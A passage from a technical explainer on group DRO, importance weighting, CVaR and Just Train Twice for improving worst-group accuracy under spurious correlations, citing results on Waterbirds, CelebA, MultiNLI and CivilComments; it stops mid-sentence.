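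Sagawa and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee for a version that draws one example at a time, from a group picked uniformly at random. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the difference between the worst-group loss after $T$ steps and the lowest achievable one. With $m$ groups, its expected value satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le \frac{2mK}{\sqrt{T}} \quad\text{with}\quad K = \sqrt{10R^2G^2 + 10B^2\log m}.$$

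Here $R$, $G$ and $B$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. Taking four times as many steps halves the bound.

The guarantee assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, meaning that its value between any two points never rises above the straight line connecting them. This is true of logistic regression but not of neural networks. The guarantee also applies to the average of the parameters over all training steps, whereas developers normally keep the parameters from a single step. The evidence that the algorithm works for neural networks therefore has to come from experiments.

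### Results with and without strong regularization

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 image network on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They first trained with standard settings until the networks fit nearly every training example. They then tried two kinds of regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. The first was a strong $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss and so favors small parameters. They raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second was early stopping, which cut the image networks' training to one pass over the data, from 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA.

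| Training | Data set | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
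| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

With standard training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. With or without it, the networks classified at least 99% of every group's training examples correctly, so little loss was left to reweight. They did badly on the worst group's test examples because they had fit its few training examples without learning to recognize new ones. Sagawa and colleagues report a gain of almost 17 points on Waterbirds, although they conclude that group DRO gives no improvement in this setting.

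Regularization keeps the network from fitting every example, so training has to favor some groups over others. With the strong $\ell_2$ penalty on CelebA, ERM fit the rare group poorly, with only 40.4% worst-group accuracy even on the training data. Group DRO reached 93.4%, and most of that accuracy carried over to test images. The penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where BERT's worst-group accuracy stayed the same or fell, so the gain there came from early stopping alone.

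The largest gaps in the table exaggerate group DRO's benefit, because strong regularization also made ERM worse than it was with standard training. After a wider search over settings for both methods, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds, 47.8% and 88.9% on CelebA, and 66.4% and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was therefore 11 to 41 points higher, while its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower. Even these worst-group gaps depend on the ERM baseline, since the best plain ERM result from Idrissi and colleagues on Waterbirds came within 6 points of group DRO.

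### An adjustment for small groups

Even with strong regularization, small groups generalize less well than large ones. In the Waterbirds run with the $\ell_2$ penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Equal training losses therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding a term that is larger for smaller groups:

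$$\min_\theta \max_g \left[ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right]$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, and the developer chooses the constant $C$ by checking accuracy on validation data. The added term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so its gradient is zero. It affects training through the group weights, because the algorithm treats a small group as if its loss were higher than it is. In ERM, the same term would only add a constant to the average loss, which wouldn't change training.

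The best value on Waterbirds was $C = 2$. This adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land, which pushes the small group's loss toward a value about 0.23 below the large group's. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C = 4$, the adjustment was too strong and improved the small groups but worsened the large ones. On CelebA, where generalization differed less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%.

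### Are fixed weights enough?

A simpler option is to give each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by sampling from every group with equal probability, and they tuned it over the same regularization settings as the other methods.

| Data set | ERM, worst group | Fixed weights, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
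| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, fixed weights achieved most of the gain. The remaining 3.4 points are about twice the standard error of the difference and may come from the adjustment for small groups, which only group DRO used. Without that adjustment, group DRO reached 84.6% with the $\ell_2$ penalty and 86.0% with early stopping, both lower than the 88.0% for fixed weights.

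On MultiNLI, fixed weights did worse than ERM. Equal sampling draws each example in the smallest group, entailments with a negation word, about 23 times as often as ERM does. But in Liu and colleagues' run, ERM already did much better on this group than on the worst one. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that fixed weights overemphasized the rare group and hurt performance on the others. Group DRO avoids this because it sets weights by loss instead of group size.

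If the loss is convex, better fixed weights could in principle match group DRO, because there are always weights for which the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss. But finding these weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem, since they depend on its solution.

If the loss isn't convex, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues show this with a data set of two points and a model with one parameter. The losses below are simplified numbers that illustrate the same effect:

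| Parameter | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\theta^*$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $\theta_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Group DRO picks $\theta^*$. If point 1 has weight $w$ and point 2 has weight $1-w$, the weighted losses are $1-w$ at $\theta_1$, 0.6 at $\theta^*$ and $w$ at $\theta_2$. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at most 0.5, so $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$ always has a lower weighted loss than $\theta^*$. This can't happen with convex losses if $\theta^*$ lies between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. At a fraction $t$ of the way from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, the losses on the two points would be at most $t$ and $1-t$, which sum to 1, so they couldn't both be 0.6.

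The counterexample shows that the two objectives can have different solutions, but neither it nor the convergence guarantee establishes that the online algorithm will find the better one in this case.

Hill and colleagues compared three ways of applying fixed weights: dropping examples from large groups, repeating examples from small ones, and weighting the loss. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the choice of method greatly affected worst-group accuracy but had almost no effect on average accuracy.

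### What if group labels are missing or wrong?

*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn et al., 2022) points out that it is often unrealistic to expect a group label for every training example. People may prefer not to reveal their gender or race, and a medical class such as lung cancer can contain subgroups that take a lot of work to label.

Their method handles data in which only some examples have group labels. For the rest, it finds the group assignment that maximizes the weighted group loss while keeping each group close to its expected share of the data. If the true assignment meets this condition, which they show is very likely, the loss it minimizes is an upper bound on the true group DRO loss. The method also doesn't require predicting any particular person's group. It improved accuracy for minority groups in tests on three image data sets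 and one tabular data set. However, estimating the groups' shares from the labeled examples assumes that labels are missing at random, which is doubtful if people in some groups are more likely to withhold them.

Validation data needs group labels too, since developers use worst-group accuracy to choose the penalty, the stopping point and $C$. Many methods that train without group labels, such as the one in *ProME* (2026), still need them for validation. Tuning is unreliable when some groups have few validation examples. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem on Waterbirds by building a validation set in which each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. They note that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

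Group DRO can help even when the training groups are only roughly right. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Group DRO trained on these groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

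Larger errors in the group assignments can remove most of the benefit. Park and colleagues tested group DRO on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color predicts their class in training but is misleading in the test data. They used groups that an algorithm had inferred. Test accuracy fell from 68.2% when the inferred groups were more than 95% accurate to 54.6% when they were about 70% accurate.

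In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) inferred groups by clustering heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the network. They got usable labels for only five of nine data sets. On one set of tissue images, switching from true to inferred labels lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 75.6% to 38.6%, below the 42.1% before any correction. On a set of smiling and unsmiling faces, the same switch raised it from 4.8% to 40.8%, even though only 20% of the images assigned to one small group belonged there. They think these swings probably occurred because each small group had only two validation images. Accuracy on such a small group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing the best network is partly luck.

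### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Park and colleagues compared group DRO with about 20 other methods, taking many of the results from a 2023 benchmark. The table shows worst-group accuracy for some of these methods. Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network's features and refits only its final layer, in this case on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. The CivilComments results use the 16 overlapping groups.

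| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 66.8% |
| Resampling | 77.7% | 87.4% | 73.3% | 72.3% |
| Loss reweighting | 86.9% | 89.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 70.6% | 76.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0% | 90.4% | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Park and colleagues' method | 91.2% | 91.4% | 74.0% | 76.8% |

Group DRO still outperforms fixed weights on MultiNLI, but does worse than them on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, it scores 8 points lower than loss reweighting. Park and colleagues say loss reweighting used class frequencies, but it probably used group frequencies. It raised worst-group accuracy on ColorMNIST from 30.9% to 73.4%, and the classes there are about the same size, so weighting by class would have had little effect.

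Group DRO's 78.6% on Waterbirds is also low compared with other experiments. Park and colleagues cite a version with early stopping and a different training setup that reached 90.7%, close to Sagawa and colleagues' 91.4%. A 12-point difference between two runs of the same method is larger than most differences between methods in the table, so the ranking on Waterbirds is weak evidence of which method is best.

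The top method in the table builds on group DRO, keeping the changing group weights and adding a penalty on the final layer's use of features that vary with the background but not with the label. *STaR-DRO* (2026) modifies the weighting rule, and finds that both its version and standard group DRO reduce group losses during fine-tuning of a language model with 70 billion parameters.

Group DRO does worse when a group has very few examples. On ColorMNIST, its worst-group accuracy was 70.7% when color matched the label for 95% of the training images, and 38.7% when it matched for 99%, which left 138 images in the smallest group. When one group was removed from training entirely, group DRO had no examples of that group to upweight, but it still reached 44.1%, compared with 16.3% for resampling and 9.7% for ERM. The method Park and colleagues proposed reached 59.6%.

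Delzer and Bender tested even smaller groups. Most of their data sets had 800 training images, with only eight in each small group. They applied group DRO to networks that ERM had already trained, so the training loss was often already low. Worst-group accuracy still rose on eight of nine data sets, including from 9.2% to 53.9% on one set of tissue images, but it barely changed on hair color in CelebA. Group DRO beat last-layer retraining on seven of the nine, although the retraining had to reuse images that the network had already fit. Group DRO often took several hundred passes over the data, and sometimes more than a thousand.

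The strongest method in that study creates new training images by editing existing ones until the network's prediction changes. A teacher, which in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, then checks whether the correct label has changed too. This method did better than group DRO on the worst group in six of the nine data sets, tied on one and did worse on two. Unlike reweighting, it adds new examples, but it needs an image generator and a reliable teacher.

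Higher worst-group accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a network's uncertainty estimates are reliable for every group. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied classifiers that return a set of possible labels, using a score threshold chosen so that the set contains the correct label 90% of the time. In one case, an ERM model's sets contained the correct label for 89% of all test images but for only 51% of those showing waterbirds on land.

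One study compared five ways of training the final layer, including group DRO, on features from four pretrained networks. With one threshold for all groups, the share of correct prediction sets in the worst group differed by up to 36 percentage points between training methods. With a separate threshold for each group, it differed by at most 2.4 points, and even ERM came close to the target. Robust training still tended to give the worst group smaller, more informative sets. Separate thresholds also require the developer to know or predict the background of each new image, while group DRO doesn't.

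## Why can weights stop mattering in large networks?

Group DRO barely helped the networks that fit every training example, and fixed example weights have the same problem. If a model has to get some examples wrong, extra weight on a group changes which ones. A large network can often get every training example right, which is called interpolation, and then the weights have no such trade-off to change.

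If some parameters give every example a loss of zero, the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i \ell_i$ is also zero for any positive weights. Losses are never negative, so the weighted and unweighted losses have the same minima. A large network has many such minima, which differ in their predictions on new inputs, so weights could still affect which one training reaches. Whether they do depends on the loss function and on how gradient descent behaves.

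### A small separable example

The usual loss for two classes is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the model's score in favor of the correct label. Data are separable if some parameters give every example a positive margin. Once a linear model has found such parameters, it can always lower the loss by scaling them up, so gradient descent keeps enlarging them. For large margins the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ turns this into

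$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 100 thus has the same effect as lowering the margin by 4.6. That is a lot when margins are around 1 and very little when they are in the hundreds.

For example, take a common example at $(1,0)$ and a rare one at $(0,1)$. The model's score is $a x_1 - b x_2$, where a positive score means the common class, so the two margins are $a$ and $b$. Give the rare example a weight of $w$ and use the simpler loss $e^{-a} + w e^{-b}$. Starting from zero and taking very small steps, gradient descent gives

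$$a = \ln(1+t), \qquad b = \ln(1+wt),$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The boundary is a line through the origin. Without weights it is always at 45° to the first axis, halfway between the examples. With $w = 100$ it starts much closer to the common example:

| Training time $t$ | Common margin $a$ | Rare margin $b$ | Angle of boundary | Class of a new input at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
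| 1 | 0.69 | 4.62 | 8.5° | Rare |
| 100 | 4.62 | 9.21 | 26.6° | Rare |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 13.82 | 33.7° | Common |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 18.42 | 36.9° | Common |

The gap between the margins levels off at 4.6 while both margins keep growing, so the boundary turns back toward 45°. The new input ends up in the same class as it would without weights.

The 45° line is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give an argument for why weights can't move it. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including three copies of it, and copies don't change which boundary is farthest from the nearest points. The argument also applies to resampling, but not to discarding examples, because that can remove the nearest points.

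Xu, Ye and Ruan prove in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) that linear models converge to this boundary for any positive weights within fixed limits. However, their bound on the remaining distance shrinks only as $1/\log t$, and in the table the model is still 8° from the boundary at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much of the weights' effect remains after a realistic amount of training.

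### How quickly does the effect fade?

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favor of one class to 256:1 in favor of the other, and trained for 1,000 passes over the data.

Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network classified as dogs, but by the end this share had no clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that had the same weights but different random starting points. The first figure is based on a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, which tends to raise agreement. Still, changing the weights by a factor of thousands seems to have affected the predicted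 labels no more than changing the random seed.

Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference to this result, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, but with the more extreme weights this took more than 100 passes through the training data, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

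An $\ell_2$ penalty restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. This fits the theory, since only the penalty keeps the parameters from growing without limit. A residual network with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, also remained sensitive to the weights after 1,000 passes. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain this, but the sensitivity disappeared when they removed the normalization.

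In another experiment, one class had fewer training examples than the other. The network favored the larger class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this.

### Do changing weights avoid the problem?

Byrd and Lipton kept each weight fixed, whereas group DRO raises a group's weight while that group's loss is high. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) analyze both as forms of "generalized reweighting", which includes any method that repeatedly updates a model on a weighted average of the example losses, even if the weights change at every step.

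The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. The gradient on each example is a multiple of that example's input, so every update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one such combination fits all the labels. Changing the example weights therefore changes the path the parameters take, but they reach the same solution whenever the training loss goes to zero.

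Zhai and colleagues prove that the loss reaches zero if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight settles at a positive value. As a demonstration, they trained a linear model on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

For very wide, fully connected networks trained with squared loss, the final predictions under reweighting and ERM provably differ by an amount that goes to zero as the width grows. With logistic loss, linear models provably converge to the maximum-margin boundary. That result doesn't extend to wide networks without regularization, because the proof for wide networks treats the network as nearly linear around its starting parameters, and logistic loss pushes the parameters infinitely far from them.

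The theorems don't directly cover a typical image or language network, because they assume unlimited training and a kind of very wide network that may behave differently from ordinary ones. They do show that changing the example weights during training isn't enough by itself to make them matter.

### Late collapse on the standard benchmarks

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when fine-tuning pretrained networks. They balanced the classes instead of the groups, which requires no group labels, and trained until the loss was close to zero. On CelebA, this took about three times as many steps as usual.

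LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes in CelebA and CivilComments by either sampling the smaller class more often or giving it a larger loss weight. With both methods, worst-group accuracy collapsed late in training and ended up no better than without balancing. They think the networks overfit the smallest group within the smaller class. In CelebA this group is blond men, and balanced sampling draws each of their 1,387 images 5.7 times as often as an image of someone who isn't blond.

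Discarding data from the larger class avoided the collapse. On CelebA, this keeps every blond man and raises the group's share of the training data from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, however, it lowered worst-group accuracy because the larger class, landbirds, includes a small group shown on water. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of that group's 184 images.

A compromise is to discard some examples from the larger class, then sample the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference. This worked best on Waterbirds and CivilComments, with worst-group accuracies of 81.1% and 77.6%. However, the gain over plain balanced sampling on Waterbirds was only 1.2 points, and discarding alone was best on CelebA, at 74.1%.

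### Early stopping and regularization

Well-tuned early stopping also appeared to reduce the collapse. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why weights help early in training. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples in each of two classes and 10 in each of two others. Under ERM, the network could tell the common classes apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made similar progress on all the distinctions by step 70.

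They reproduce this in a simplified model with squared loss, where each example's features are free parameters. If common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, ERM takes $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to learn the slowest distinction as the fastest, or about 3.2 times as long for $R = 10$. With weights proportional to one over the square root of class size, that ratio drops to about 1.1, and it does not exceed $\sqrt{2}$ for any $R$. Both versions end with the same fit, so the weights help only by changing how quickly the model learns each distinction.

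Wang and colleagues measured the benefit of early stopping using a 2% sample of CelebA and a test set with equal numbers from each group. Weighted cross-entropy reached 84.9% accuracy with early stopping and 79.3% without it. However, Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies of real applications in which reweighting did not significantly improve on ERM even with early stopping.

In wide networks trained with squared loss, an $\ell_2$ penalty can't do much to restore the weights' effect unless it is strong enough to worsen the training fit. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the average training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$ under the penalty, the predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, plus a term that vanishes as width grows. This agrees with the group DRO experiments, where the useful penalties were far stronger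 than usual. Regularization also makes weights hard to interpret, as Byrd and Lipton point out, because the effect of a 10:1 weighting then depends on the strength of the penalty.

### Changing the loss function

Weights fade under logistic loss because its tail is exponential, which turns a weight into a fixed shift in the margin. Wang and colleagues replace the tail with a polynomial one, such as $1/m$. In the two-example case, training then minimizes $1/a + w/b$, and the margins approach the ratio

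$$\frac{b}{a} = w^{1/3}.$$

With $w = 100$, the rare example's margin stays about 4.6 times as large as the common one's, and the boundary settles at about 12° instead of returning to 45°.

The usual weights are too small because of the cube root. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of a linear classifier, a class with a tenth as many examples as the other needs a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. With that weight, the test error can go to zero as the data grow, under assumptions that include far more dimensions than examples. But the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough.

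Another option is to build different margins into the loss. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, propose the vector-scaling loss, which for two classes is

$$\omega_y \log\left(1 + e^{\iota_y} e^{-\Delta_y m}\right).$$

The vector-scaling loss has three adjustable numbers for each class $y$: a weight $\omega_y$, an additive adjustment $\iota_y$ and a multiplier $\Delta_y$. Kini and colleagues prove that for linear models on separable data, only the multiplier affects the final boundary. If the rare class has a multiplier of 0.5 and the common class has a multiplier of 1, the rare class ends up with twice the margin of the common class.

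The same multiplier works against the rare class at first, because when all scores are zero it affects the gradient like a loss weight of 0.5. Kini and colleagues therefore combine it with additive adjustments, which counteract the early harm and lose influence later.

Wang and colleagues compared these losses on the CelebA sample, which has 3,255 images, only 33 of them in the smallest group. They trained every network until it interpolated the data.

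| Method | Average accuracy, balanced groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no weights | 79.6% | 43.1% |
| Cross-entropy, weighted | 79.3% | 43.1% |
| Vector-scaling loss | 82.6% | 51.3% |
| Polynomial tail, weighted | 82.4% | 53.3% |
| Cross-entropy with group DRO | 84.8% | 60.4% |
| Polynomial tail with group DRO | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| Cross-entropy, larger groups cut to 33 images | 82.3% | 72.1% |

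The new losses raised worst-group accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Discarding 96% of the data raised it by 29 points, though that result is noisy (standard error 8.6 points). Group DRO also helped even though the model fit the training data perfectly, which suggests that real training can stop well short of the limit the theorems describe.

The new losses need careful tuning too. On images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs, the vector-scaling loss scored 58.6% with settings from the published range, below the 60.5% for plain cross-entropy. A wider search raised it to 69.3%, compared with 67.3% for the polynomial-tailed loss.

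### Models that cannot fit everything

Weights keep their effect in models too small to interpolate, that is, to fit all the training data. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths on CelebA, with weights that made each group count equally. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while those that interpolated had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, with a simpler type of model, the best small model had an error of 26.6% and the best interpolating model had an error of 42.4%.

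They suggest that a large model can rely on the background for most images and memorize the exceptions. A small model can't memorize them all, so heavy weights on the exceptions push it to use the bird itself. In their simulations, however, larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were the same size. LaBonte and colleagues also found that larger pretrained networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy, provided they used a suitable form of class balancing.

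Contradictory data can also prevent interpolation. If the same comment appears once as toxic and once as non-toxic, no model can fit both labels. Giving the toxic copy a weight of 3 moves the best prediction from 50% to 75% toxic. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear models, weights permanently affect the part of the solution that depends on inseparable data.

Weights should also matter when a network trains on each example only once, because they scale the example's gradient before the network has had repeated chances to memorize the example. In the earlier group DRO experiments on images, a single pass was enough for large gains over ERM.

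Last-layer retraining is an intermediate case, since the number of parameters it refits may be close to the number of examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the best weight for the rarer of two classes in this setting. Let $\pi$ be its share of the data, $r = (1-\pi)/\pi$ the usual weight, and $\delta$ the number of feature dimensions divided by the number of examples. The weight that equalizes the two classes' error rates is

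$$\rho = r + (r-1)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per dimension, the usual weight is 4 and the best weight is 7. The weight needed to equalize the errors goes to infinity as $\delta$ approaches $2\pi$, and beyond that point no weight can equalize them. When $\delta$ is below $2\pi$, the theory favors weighting over discarding data, which leaves even fewer examples per dimension.

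The derivation assumes squared loss and features that follow a bell-shaped distribution around each class's average. Real features also carry much less information than their number suggests, so Stromberg and colleagues count only the dimensions needed to explain 99% of the variance, which is three for a task on CelebA. With 20 retraining examples, the formula raises the weight from 3.8 to about 5.3, and this greatly reduced error on the worse class. With 1,000 examples, the formula leaves the weight at about 3.8, but a different weight worked best in the experiment, possibly because of a small shift between the retraining and test data.

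## Can a model's own errors stand in for group labels?

Group DRO and group-balanced sampling both need a group label for every training example. Without these labels, a developer can still compute each example's loss, and neglected groups tend to have high losses. Several methods therefore use high loss or misclassification in place of group labels. The best known is Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains one network briefly, then trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified.

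### Training on the worst fraction

A more direct method minimizes conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, CVaR is the average of the 50 highest losses. Minimizing it resembles OHEM, which updates a detector only on the highest-loss regions, but the aim here is to protect groups that nobody has identified.

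An equivalent definition gives each example a weight $q_i$ and puts a cap on the weights:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_q \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta) \quad\text{with}\quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^n q_i = 1.$$

The maximum puts the largest allowed weight on the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest losses, which leaves no weight for the rest.

This form shows why CVaR bounds the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. Suppose a group has a share $p \ge \alpha$ of the data, or $pn$ members. If each member gets a weight of $1/(pn)$ and every other example gets zero, the weighted sum of losses is the group's average loss. These weights respect the cap because $1/(pn) \le 1/(\alpha n)$, so CVaR, which is the maximum over all allowed weights, is at least as large as the group's average loss. For example, if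 CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 0.6, every group with at least 5% of the data has an average loss of at most 0.6, however the groups are defined. The bound is weaker for a smaller group, whose average loss is at most $\alpha/p$ times the CVaR, since losses are never negative.

The bound can be far too high, though. Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples form a group with a loss of 0.4 each, while 50 unrelated examples have a loss of 3 each. CVaR at 5% is 3, and training on it puts all the weight on the unrelated examples and gives the group no weight.

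Choosing $\alpha$ is also awkward in practice. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha = 0.2$, but waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the data, so the guarantee only limits the loss on this group to 17 times the CVaR. On CelebA, the best value was 0.0085, the share of the smallest group, which is about one image in a minibatch of 128.

### Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice

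Nam and colleagues proposed Learning from Failure (LfF) in 2020. It trains two networks side by side, with the biased network's training weighted toward easy examples and the main network's toward examples the biased one gets wrong. The biased network uses the loss $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is $p^q$ times the cross-entropy gradient. With $q = 0.5$, an example at $p = 0.9$ keeps 95% of its gradient and one at $p = 0.05$ keeps 22%, which is roughly the reverse of focal loss.

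The main network weights each example by comparing its cross-entropy under the biased network, $\ell_B$, with its cross-entropy under the main network, $\ell_D$:

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

A waterbird on land with $\ell_B = 3$ and $\ell_D = 1$ gets a weight of 0.75, while a waterbird on water with $\ell_B = 0.1$ and $\ell_D = 0.9$ gets 0.1. The weights change throughout training because both networks are being updated.

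JTT decides which examples to emphasize only once:

1. Train a network with ERM for $T$ passes over the data.
2. Collect the error set, which is every training example that this network misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set with $\lambda$ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second network on the new set with ERM.

The first run has to be short, because a network that has fit all its training data leaves no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues chose 60 passes for the first run, 100 copies of each misclassified example, and up to 300 passes for the second run. They chose one first-run pass and 50 copies on CelebA, and two passes and six copies on MultiNLI and CivilComments. For both image data sets, tuning also selected the strong $\ell_2$ penalties that group DRO had needed. As with other weighting methods, the copies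 do little if the second network can fit all the training data.

The table shows worst-group accuracy for each method, with average accuracy in brackets. Only Group DRO uses group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues tuned every method on validation data with group labels.

| Data set | ERM | CVaR | LfF | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 75.9% (96.0%) | 78.0% (91.2%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
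| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 60.5% (92.5%) | 58.8% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

Averaged over the four data sets, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 16 points higher than ERM's, and its average accuracy was 4 points lower. JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average, ranging from about half on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. CVaR helped much less. Its only large gain was 17 points on CelebA, where its average accuracy was 13 points lower than ERM's.

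Two of these results are less impressive than they look. On CivilComments, balancing toxic and non-toxic comments gives about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO. On Waterbirds, JTT scored only about a point higher than the best plain ERM result from Idrissi and colleagues.

### What is in the error set?

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group where ERM does worst. Those images were still only 19.1% of the set. The published rates make it possible to estimate the rest of the set, and what happens to each group's share of the training data after copying:

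| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share before copying | Share after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |

More than half of the images in the error set are waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct class. The first network probably misclassifies them because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Copying the error set therefore changes the balance between classes as well as backgrounds, and brings the four groups much closer in size.

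Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for how many of the errors should come from minority groups, meaning those where the background and the bird don't match. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples where they do match, and suppose the first network predicts the label that goes with the background except for a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. It then gets a fraction $\epsilon$ of the matching examples wrong and a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the mismatched ones. By Bayes' rule, the minority share of the errors is

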